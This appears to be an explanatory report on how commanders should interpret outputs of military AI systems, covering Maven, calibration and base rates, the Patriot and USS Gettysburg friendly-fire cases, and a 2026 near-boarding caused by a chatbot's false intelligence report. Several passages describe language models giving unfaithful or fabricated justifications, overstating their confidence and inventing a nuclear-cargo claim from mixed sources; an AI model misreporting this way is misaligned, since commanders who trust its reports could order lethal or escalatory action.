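# Interpreting the outputs and intent of military AI systems

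## What do military AI systems tell commanders, and why does it need interpreting?

Military AI systems turn data from sensors, databases and reports into outputs that people or other machines act on, such as a name beside a dot on a radar screen, a list of targets, a paragraph of text or a change of course. Headquarters use AI decision-support systems, which analyse data and give a commander assessments, targets or options, while a person formally decides. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) sorts the tasks that vendors and officials propose for these systems into awareness, such as mapping friendly and enemy forces; planning, such as pairing weapons with targets; and prediction, such as early warning of war. Products often combine these tasks. Early demonstrations showed a "battle buddy" that identified enemy units, drafted plans and sent commands to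 a drone, all through one chat window.

Commanders wanted help of this sort, and could misuse it, long before computers. Probasco and colleagues retell Herodotus's story of Croesus, who asked an oracle whether he should march against the Persians and was told that he would destroy a great empire. He marched and destroyed his own. The oracle's answer was true, but Croesus acted on a belief that it did not support. People who misread a machine make the same mistake about its output or intent. Preventing this mistake requires translation, which means restating a message or recommendation from one decision process so that the other can act on it correctly.

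People can misread a system by trusting its output too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt, and it can lead an officer to fire on a mislabeled target. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice because a machine gave it, which can lead an officer to dismiss a correct warning.

### Maven, GenAI.mil and the 2026 strategy

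The largest American example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 Pentagon programme, Project Maven. It combines satellite imagery, drone video, intelligence reports and logistics records on one map and automatically detects possible targets. Defense News' *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024) reports that in May 2024 the Army gave the software firm Palantir a $480 million contract to expand Maven from a limited number of operators to thousands of users at five combatant commands. These are the headquarters that run American operations by region or function. In 2026 the deputy defence secretary made Maven's long-term use official across the forces. Soldiers still give final approval for the use of weapons, according to Newsbeast's *Πόλεμος με τη συμμετοχή της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of a Reuters report.

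Use of Maven has kept spreading. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reported that an agreement of 1 October opened the system to every Marine command, and that some 5,500 Marines had used it in a single month that summer. He also relayed defence officials' claims that they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, and that it processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Two thousand targets in 96 hours averages about one every three minutes. That average does not measure how long anyone looked at a given target, since many analysts work in parallel and some targets may have been on file before the war. But staff cannot read 6 million pages a day, so they read the software's interpretation of the text instead.

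GenAI.mil, which serves a wider group of people inside the Pentagon, is a portal to commercial large language models, AI systems that learn from text and produce text, including reports, plans and stated reasons. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined later. In June 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, claimed that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Pentagon, counted 1.6 million people who had used the portal at all in its first six months. Both figures can be right only if nearly everyone who had tried the portal used it daily, so Michael was probably counting everyone who had ever logged in. By late September an official was claiming more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026). On any of these counts, a large part of a workforce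 of about three million has tried it.

The Department of War (2026) set the policy behind this growth in a memorandum of 9 January 2026, which created seven projects. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it). More important for anyone who has to read the outputs, the Secretary ordered that the newest commercial models reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. He also judged the risks of moving too slowly greater than those of "imperfect alignment", meaning systems whose behaviour departs from what their users want. The Decoder found the same trade-off in a later Navy strategy, which would put language models aboard warships, where they must work even when communications are jammed.

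The 30-day rule has some merit, since newer models usually make fewer mistakes, but it also makes outputs harder to interpret. An officer who has learned over months where one model tends to go wrong may find that its replacement goes wrong somewhere else. The same memorandum also lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove.

In November 2026 the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order in September replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the office's programmes continue as before. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, noted that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate. Maven's outputs still need the same checking.

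### Five kinds of output

What reaches a commander, directly or through other machines, takes five forms.

- A label on a track. A track is the record that a combat system keeps of one detected object, with its position, movement and assigned identity. The label is the identity: "hostile aircraft", for instance, or "tank".
- A score or a ranked list. Software might give each course of action, meaning each candidate plan that a staff compares, a probability of success. Such numbers help only if they have calibration, an agreement between stated confidence and how often the statement proves true.
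- Written prose. During the Iran war US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built a tool inside Maven that gives its commander a summary of the past 24 hours in about 15 seconds. The work used to take four to five people hours to do, by the account of a command official in The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*; nobody has independently confirmed the saving.
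- Messages between machines. Data feeds from the same command now run straight to the dashboard of the commander responsible for the Middle East, where slides and emails once went. No officer writes a covering note, so the reader depends on provenance, the record of where a claim came from and what happened to it on the way.
- The behaviour of an uncrewed vehicle. Suppose that an uncrewed boat turns towards a frigate. Nobody has sent the frigate's captain a message, yet the captain must decide what the turn means.

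Probasco and colleagues don't count the steering of drones and missiles as decision support, because no person uses that output to make a decision. The steering may, however, be the only output the opposing force sees.

These forms differ in how far anyone can check them. In *Fighting with Data*, C. Anthony Pfaff (2026) of the US Army War College gives the example of software that identifies a tank. A person can check the label against the sensor image, which is simple in concept but, Pfaff concedes, often hard in practice. A plan can't be checked this way, because nobody can know beforehand whether it will work. The outcome doesn't settle whether the plan was good either, since the best available plan may fail and one based on a chance correlation may succeed. Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Puzzles, such as matching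 a radio signal to a known transmitter, have a right answer that more data can bring closer. Mysteries, such as what the enemy intends, may never yield an answer that anyone could recognise as right.

Probasco and colleagues make a similar point with a coin. After a thousand tosses, an observer can be confident that the chance of heads is one half but still can't predict the next toss. When a commander asks where the enemy will move next, the answer is partly unpredictable in the same way. This uncertainty is easy to miss because a label and a forecast can appear on the same screen, in the same type and with two decimal places.

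Written answers pose a separate problem because a language model can combine sources into a claim that none of them contains. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom described a hypothetical system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment records that predicts which units will be least ready in the next 60 days. Lee meant this as a warning about secrecy, but it is also a problem for the reader, who has no original document to check the answer against.

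### A staff's decision process and a model's

Armies have an established process for turning a problem into an order. In the US Army's version, a headquarters receives a mission, and its staff works out what the higher commander wants, what is known and what it must assume. The commander issues an intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state, which guides subordinates when plans fail. The staff then develops several courses of action, plays each one against a likely enemy response and compares them by agreed criteria. The commander chooses one, and the staff writes the order. Each step produces a written record that a sceptic can challenge, such as a list of assumptions or a table of criteria and their weights.

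A neural network, the type of program behind most current AI, works differently and does not need a list of assumptions. It converts its input, such as an image or a text, into numbers. Successive layers of arithmetic, using weights set during training, transform those numbers into others, called the internal representation. A classifier uses this representation to compute one score for each of its categories. A language model uses it to compute a probability for every possible next fragment of a word; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

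A language model can write such a list on request, and engineers can make it work through a staff's steps in writing. Many models also produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. The result may look just like staff work but not be a faithful explanation, meaning one that reports what actually determined the output. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can fabricate justifications.

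A commander who is unsure of a staff officer's advice can ask the officer what it rests on. The officer may rationalise, as people do, but he or she did the analysis, can admit to guessing part of it, and can go and find out. A classifier can't answer questions. A language model can, but when a user asks why it recommended the northern route, it generates the answer by the same process that generated the recommendation, and that answer may have little to do with how the model arrived at the route.

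Officers also share a doctrine with their commander, and with it a vocabulary. In American military usage, to "fix" an enemy is to stop that force from moving. A language model has learned the word from both civilian and military texts and will usually get the sense right from context. When it gets the sense wrong, the mistake may be hard to notice because the staff prose can be just as fluent. Probasco and colleagues worry that a conversational interface encourages operators to think of the system as something like a human companion. Operators who think of it that way are likely to assume that it uses words as they do.

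Officers also answer for bad advice with their reputations and sometimes their careers, and a commander can weigh their advice accordingly. A system has nothing at stake, so its confident wording doesn't carry that weight. The people who built, bought and used the system bear the blame for its bad advice.

Besides giving advice, the software does work that staff used to do. The fire-support staff of the XVIII Airborne Corps, an American headquarters that experimented with Maven for years, needed only 20 people for work that had taken far more during the Iraq War, according to a 2024 report that Pfaff cites. He describes the change as a shift from assembling the picture to testing what it means. That is a sensible division of labour, but the people who used to assemble the picture knew where its weak spots were, and their successors have to learn this some other way.

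### Three senses of a machine's "intent"

When officers say what a system "wants" or "is trying to do", they can mean three different things. The uncrewed boat is again an example, this time guarding a harbour.

In the first sense, the boat's intent is the goal its users have set, say, to keep unknown craft 500 metres from the pier. The evidence for it is in orders and software settings. In the second sense, intent is the plan that observers infer from the boat's behaviour. If it crosses the bow of a fishing vessel three times, anyone watching will conclude that it is blocking the way, and more observations can strengthen or overturn that conclusion. The third sense is declared intention. A language model on board may transmit "Holding position, no hostile purpose", and the test is whether statements of this kind match what the boat does afterwards.

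The three senses can differ without any malfunction that an outsider would notice. The users may have drawn the 500-metre zone badly, so that the boat blocks a lawful channel nobody meant to close. The sentence may come from software that has no connection to the steering. None of the three senses requires the boat to have a mind. When people argue about "what the machine intended", often one is talking about the settings and another about the manoeuvre.

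### One's own system, an ally's, an adversary's

How much of this evidence a commander can reach depends on who owns the system.

A force's staff can look up the goal of its own system, inspect the logs and run tests. Probasco and colleagues suggest asking which tasks the system is meant for, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how its operators understand its outputs. Owning a system does not guarantee answers, however, because a company may hold some of the knowledge. This is the case with Maven, which The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons* describes as a commercial platform that the government owns and a contractor operates.

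An ally may share the output but withhold the model, the data or the test results. The training data matter a good deal. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on pictures of Houston may do badly in Germany, where the landscape looks different. A liaison officer who receives a partner's target label has the same reason to ask where the partner's training data came from. The officer can at least expect the partner to want the label read correctly.

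An adversary often wants to mislead commanders, so either the behaviour of its vehicles or its public statements may be deceptive. Public statements about military AI also vary widely. A Russian text that Probasco and colleagues quote expects AI to lead to "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment", which the coin example shows to be impossible. Australian defence researchers wrote in 2020 that the AI of the time could not make high-level strategic decisions. Officers who believed the Russian claim might act on a machine's warning sooner than officers who did not, but a published sentence is weak evidence of how a staff would respond to a real warning.

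A signal is a statement or act meant to tell another party what the sender will do. A costly signal is one that others believe because sending it involves a sacrifice or risk that a bluffer would not accept. When a crewed warship turns towards a frigate, the frigate's captain can assume that somebody on the bridge chose to turn. An uncrewed boat may make the same turn because its owners ordered it, because a rule in its software applied, or because a sensor failed, and the three look alike from the frigate.

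## What does a machine's label, score or probability mean?

The frigate's captain, watching an uncrewed boat turn, has to guess why it turned, because no sensor can record the cause. A label on a radar screen rests on a similar guess, but the software makes it before anyone looks at the screen.

### From echo to label

A combat system links successive radar echoes into a track, then compares the track with stored descriptions of flying objects. Patriot, the American air-defence missile system, identifies hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic challenge, according to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The operator sees only the result. MIT Technology Review describes a control station that displays the computers' conclusions as icons.

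Identification friend or foe (IFF) is an electronic challenge. A ship or ground station transmits a coded signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies. IFF has several modes, only some of them encrypted. Because IFF needs the aircraft's cooperation, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* treats it separately from non-cooperative methods, which use whatever a sensor can observe without the aircraft's help.

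A correct reply to an identification query is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy. Enemy missiles don't reply, but neither does a friendly jet with a dead transponder, and a crew without the current codes can't send a coded query. Armed forces have nonetheless long treated silence as strong evidence of an enemy. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989) put the burden of proof on the aircraft and said that crews would almost certainly judge it hostile and fire if it failed to prove itself friendly.

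"Hostile" on a screen means roughly that the track met the stored criteria and nothing ruled it out as a threat. How likely the object is to be a missile also depends on how many missiles and how many harmless objects are in the sky, which the label leaves out.

### Base rates

Suppose that one track in every 1,000 is a hostile missile. The software labels 99% of missiles "hostile", but it also mistakenly gives that label to 1% of everything else. A "hostile" label is then right about 9% of the time, not 99% as one might assume.

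Counting shows why. Of 100,000 tracks, 100 are missiles, and 99 of these get the label. The other 99,900 are harmless, but 1% of them, or 999, get it too. That makes 1,098 "hostile" labels, of which 99 are correct. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(missile | label) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

The 0.001 is the base rate, the share of tracks that are missiles. If an enemy launches a mass attack and one track in ten is a missile, the same label from the same software is right about 92% of the time.

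A second check helps a great deal if it fails for different reasons from the first. With the same error rates, it passes 98 of the 99 correctly labelled missiles but only 10 of the 999 false alarms, which raises the share of labels that are right from 9% to about 91%. If both checks fail for the same reason, the share stays at 9%.

Whether to shoot at a 9% chance of a missile also depends on how bad each mistake would be. A captain who considers a missed missile twenty times as bad as a destroyed friendly aircraft should, on expected losses alone, fire whenever the chance of a missile exceeds one in 21, or about 5%. In the example, that captain would fire every time the label appeared and destroy ten friendly aircraft for each missile. That makes a third option, such as a radio call or another ten seconds of tracking, very valuable.

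### The Patriot losses of 2003

The two accidents that follow involved automated systems, not modern AI. Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system apply criteria that engineers wrote, whereas a neural network learns its weights from examples. Like users of a neural classifier, the crews still had to decide in very little time how far to believe a label. The older software was easier to investigate because investigators could read Patriot's criteria and judge whether they were sensible.

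Patriot's task in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general air-defence role, though crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. That is more than 4,000 sorties for each missile engaged. The Board judged the missile defence a substantial success, but the batteries also shot down two friendly jets, killing three aircrew.

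On the night of 22 March a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's display showed it with the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, coming straight at them. They challenged the track by IFF and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they believed they were under attack and fired, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The Tornado had met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile just by starting its descent. The criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, and the British board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and reflected the threat from Iraq. The Cove's *Lessons Learned*, an Australian Army discussion of the case, asks how the software could have classified the aircraft as a missile when it was flying as one of a pair. The jet was also keeping to the published speed and height for a return to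 its base.

Little of this could help the battery's crew. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had no wide view of the airspace. They had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Their encrypted mode worked, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The Ministry of Defence notes that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the jet's flight path changed.

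The British board listed eight contributory factors, among them the criteria, the rules of engagement, crew training, the missing codes and the route that planners had given the aircraft. Caplin (2004), the minister who reported the findings to Parliament, also said no single cause was to blame. US Central Command put more weight on the transponder and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British account is more useful because it includes the criteria. The transponder failure explains why the jet wasn't identified as friendly, but someone had also decided that an aircraft that sent no reply and descended steeply enough would be classified as a missile.

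On 2 April two Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). This time the software had classified the jet as a ballistic missile, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory. Less is public about what this crew believed, and the Defense Science Board cautioned that the data were often too thin to establish exact causes. But the error was not unique. In *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery, described false ballistic missiles on the screens. Some corresponded to nothing and others to American aircraft.

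Hawley reports that operational tests before the war had revealed misclassified tracks, but developers had not fully fixed the fault and trainers had not taught crews about it. The Patriot community prized "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of training on ballistic missiles had also eroded the skill of following all air traffic. Hawley calls what happened automation bias but warns against blaming the operators too much, since they had done what the Army trained them to do.

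By his count, American units fired in 11 engagements, two of them (18%) against friendly aircraft. Decisions to fire were therefore right 82% of the time, compared with 9% in the worked example. The difference comes from the false-alarm rate. Two wrongful engagements in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, whereas a 1% rate would have meant 410. The comparison is rough because one aircraft can pass many batteries. The Board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions, so even a tiny error rate will lead to deaths.

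In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took the base-rate argument to its extreme, arguing that there was never a reason to fire at an aircraft because the Iraqi air force was not flying. He was right, but a crew could use this reasoning only if they knew they were looking at an aircraft. Once the software displayed the target as a missile, the absence of Iraqi planes no longer seemed relevant.

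The Defense Science Board traced part of the trouble to a similar mismatch. Patriot's largely automatic procedure would suit a heavy missile attack, when most tracks that look dangerous are dangerous, but in Iraq nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The Board wanted operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training to support this.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Late on 21 December 2024 (GMT), the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind its target.

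The Washington Times (2025) reports that the jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown". The crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles of the kind that Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at the ships that night. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes two mistaken beliefs behind this error. Observers aboard the Gettysburg thought that all friendly aircraft had landed, and that both IFF and Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, were working. Operators who didn't know about the IFF fault had just come on shift.

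The error came largely from the belief that everyone had landed. This amounted to a base rate of zero for friendly aircraft, so an unknown object flying towards the carrier almost had to be an enemy. The lack of an IFF response then seemed to confirm it.

The investigators found "multiple data points" that should have marked the jets as friendly. In the minute when the firing began, a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed "blue tracks", the symbols for friendly forces, on a supposed missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain still did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

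Several checks that might have caught the mistake were weak at the same time. Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes a list of recurring IFF faults, including stale returns and a failure to match replies with tracks from other sensors. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites an account that the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. The cruiser had also cut back its radar coverage to land a helicopter, and the early-warning aircraft overhead was having radar trouble.

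The investigators held the commanding officer responsible. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, and added that people at several levels could have prevented it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also blames too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup", which means watchstanders stepping in when a colleague makes a mistake. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group.

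The investigators judged the captain's decision against all the information available to him, a demanding standard when his own watch team didn't know that IFF was down. They considered the standard fair because he could have learned of the faults and reduced the danger. Senior officers conceded that the IFF software problem also affected ships other than cruisers. The War Zone reports that the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis.

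### Scores and calibration

Newer software often puts a number beside the label, such as "hostile, 0.87". The number may be no more than the result of a formula that ranks tracks. An officer can read it as a probability only if it is calibrated. Write p̂ for the stated probability, and let Y be 1 if the statement proves true and 0 if it does not. The software is calibrated when

P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p, for every value p that it gives.

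Of all the tracks that it scores 0.8, in other words, eight in ten should turn out to be missiles. Testers usually sort the scores into bins, say from 0.7 to 0.8, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of statements that proved true. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share true in bin b − average score in bin b|

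Here n_b is the number of statements in bin b, and N is the total. A low figure can be misleading. Suppose software scores 800 tracks at 0.1, and 80 of them are missiles, exactly as the score predicts. It scores another 200 at 0.9, but only 120 of them are missiles. The error is only 0.06, yet the high scores, on which a crew would fire, overstate the probability of a missile by 30 percentage points.

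Perfect calibration does not make software useful either. If the software gave every track in the earlier example a score of 0.001, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the scores would not help anyone distinguish one track from another.

Software that is well calibrated on a test range can also be poorly calibrated in the field. Suppose engineers test the software from the worked example on a range where half of the tracks are missiles. A "hostile" label is right 99% of the time there, so 0.99 would be the correct probability to display beside it. If only one track in 1,000 is a missile in the field, the correct probability for the same label falls to 0.09.

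Chuan Guo and colleagues reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that neural networks used to classify images at the time were more confident than their accuracy justified. Dividing a network's raw scores by a single number, fitted on spare examples, removed most of the mismatch. This correction depends on new data resembling those examples. CSET points out that combat data are scarce, and nine ballistic missiles in a month are too few to establish whether a score of 0.8 means the system is right eight times in ten. It advises commanders to prepare their forces to change software settings as conditions and risk tolerance change.

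### A score for the danger of nuclear war

Nobody can calibrate a score for an event that has never happened, such as an American nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. The KGB nevertheless built a computer model to warn of one. Most of what is publicly known about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government partly declassified in 2015.

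The model, VRYAN, was named after a Russian phrase for a surprise nuclear missile attack. It went into service in 1979 and held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees fed it new data. It set the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored Soviet power as a share of that. Its experts considered a score of 60 safe and 70 a comfortable margin, but thought that below 40 the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The Politburo, the Soviet leadership, reportedly received results every month.

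VRYAN measured relative strength, but its users read the result as a warning about American intentions because KGB analysts had already assumed that the United States might strike if it ever gained decisive superiority. No amount of data in the model could test this assumption, yet a falling score made the fear look like a measurement. The reviewers suspected that such a number appealed to leaders who had nearly all trained as engineers. The National Security Archive quotes an article about the Soviet military that mentions a Soviet method of computerising the world balance of power and calls its results "highly objective, empirically provable".

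The fear also had other sources, including new American missiles and harsh speeches on both sides. In 1981 the KGB's chief, Yuri Andropov, told his officers that Washington was preparing for war and ordered them to look for signs of an attack. The American reviewers concluded that key Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid. They were much less sure how far the model had caused the fear, and wrote that its influence on Politburo thinking "is not clear". They found no link to operational plans, and many senior KGB specialists reportedly had serious reservations about Andropov's views. The review relays a claim that Moscow would attack within weeks of the score falling below 40, but the censors removed the source, so the claim deserves little weight.

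Historians have also asked how frightened Soviet leaders really were. The CIA (1997) concluded in *A Cold War Conundrum* that genuine fear was closer to the truth than a propaganda campaign. Documents published by the National Security Archive suggest that some leaders were only "rattling their pots and pans", partly to keep new American missiles out of Western Europe. The evidence favours the view that some of the leadership was afraid and that VRYAN supported a belief its builders already held.

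American analysts also made a mistake in 1984, when they stated firmly that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of war. Reviewers in 1990 objected more to the certainty of this conclusion than to the conclusion itself. They would have presented each explanation with the probability that it was true and the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. This applies the captain's calculation from the worked example to a whole government.

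The best-known case of a disbelieved alarm occurred on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty at the early-warning centre, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the alarm. Petrov compared the alarm with what a real attack would look like. This is better than dismissing every alarm, because an officer who did that would be right about the false ones but would miss a real attack.

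### What "likely" means

Many assessments reach commanders in words. American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which ties each of seven sets of terms to a range of probability.

| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
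| likely, probable | 55–80% |
| very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

On this scale an analyst would have to call the "hostile" track of the worked example "very unlikely" to be a missile.

The directive also distinguishes likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how good the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment are. It bars analysts from putting both in the same sentence. Software that prints "confidence: 0.87" blurs the distinction, because an officer who knows the directive could read the number as a rating of the sources.

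Readers interpret the same term differently unless someone shows them the scale. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for national estimates, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

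In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Bonnie Wintle, Hannah Fraser and colleagues tested the modern scale, ICD 203, on 924 people. With no guidance, readers' interpretations matched the scale only 32% of the time. This rose to 66% when the text gave the range in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". A link to the full table or a pop-up note did not help substantially.

Language models now read and write words such as "likely" and "doubtful" too. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), Catarina Belém and colleagues gave models and people statements in which a speaker used such words, and asked what probability the speaker had in mind. Seven of ten models answered much as people did. But whether the statement was true affected the models' answers far more than people's, because the models mixed the speaker's view with what they had learned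 in training. A model that did this when summarizing an intelligence report could overstate or understate a source's doubts.

Zhisheng Tang and colleagues compared models with human readers in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed with people on some English terms for uncertainty and differed on others, and they also diverged in Chinese contexts. This matters for allied staffs and anyone who runs foreign documents through a model, because "likely" may mean a different probability after translation.

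A model that understands a word like "likely" in someone else's sentence may still not use it accurately. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Miao Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that models tended to be overconfident when asked to state their confidence, with figures clustered between 80% and 100%. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Mark Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that people overrated the accuracy of models' answers, and that longer explanations raised people's confidence without making the answers more accurate. The gap between perceived and actual accuracy narrowed when the wording matched the model's internal probabilities.

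Newer models have replaced those in all four studies, so nobody should rely on the exact figures today. A headquarters can cheaply repeat the tests on the model it uses. It can also require a number beside every "likely", though Xiong's results suggest that it should check that number against outcomes before relying on it.

### Displays that show uncertainty

A display can show how uncertain a contact's identity is by blurring its icon. Richard Finger and Ann Bisantz tested this in *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decision-making task* (2002), in which people sorted radar contacts into friendly and hostile. Participants who saw only icons that were more blurred when the identity was less certain did at least as well as those who also saw numerical probabilities. This is encouraging for crews with little time to read figures, but laboratory conditions are very different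 from those during a missile attack.

People can also misread maps that show uncertainty. Lace Padilla and colleagues studied how people read hurricane forecasts in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (2017). Many people who saw a widening cone of possible paths thought the storm was growing. Others saw the possible paths as separate lines and expected more damage at a place if one of the lines crossed it. An officer could make either mistake with a map of where an enemy column might be by morning.

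More seriously, a display can show only the uncertainty that its designers built into the calculation. A percentage beside the Tornado's symbol would have come from the same over-broad criteria and might well have been high. The Gettysburg's watch needed a simple warning that IFF was not working. After the Tornado inquiry, the commander of the RAF's Strike Command similarly recommended a cockpit warning light that comes on in every type of IFF failure. He also wanted a controller to check each aircraft's IFF after take-off, which would catch faults that a warning light would miss.

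How officers respond to a percentage depends partly on how much they trust the machine. They also have to pass the percentage on to others. If a watch officer sees "hostile, 60%" but types only "hostile" into a message, its readers won't know that the machine's figure was only 60%.

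## How do errors in software outputs pass into military orders?

A watch officer who drops the 60% from a message is seldom the only one to alter it. Most reports pass through several people and programs before they lead to an order, and any of them may shorten the report, reword it or merge it with other material. Each change makes earlier mistakes harder to find, unless the report keeps its provenance.

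### A chatbot's inference about a ship's cargo

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported this for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed sources.

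An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts in government files and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-related, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian version of a CNN article, describes such reports as documents that military officials trust.

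Commanders began to prepare an interception. Two of the sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and one of them and another source said that military aircraft were already in the air. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN as reporting that officials looked into the origins of the report only just before the operation. According to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, they went back to the original data, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding.

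The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. A finished report in the standard format used to be modest evidence that somebody had spent hours reading the sources. Software can produce the same layout in seconds, whether or not anyone has checked the content, so a commander can now infer much less from the format.

The claim was also easy to believe. In April 2026 American forces seized another ship, and President Trump said it held "a gift from China, perhaps", as SAN's *Trump says ship seized by US had ‘gift from China’ for Iran* reports. China rejected the allegation. An officer who remembered this would have found a second shipment plausible, although the date of the false report is not public and it may have come before the seizure.

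CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Nobody has published the ship's name. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that it is not known which checks the report passed before it reached the people preparing the operation, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had added its own interpretation. It is also unclear who ordered the aircraft up and how long the final check took.

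Later accounts disagree about who combined the sources. Hindustan Times reports that the chatbot did, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst gave it a mix of secret and public material. An analyst who chose the inputs could have listed them for a reader, but a chatbot that combined the sources itself may have drawn on intercepts the analyst never opened.

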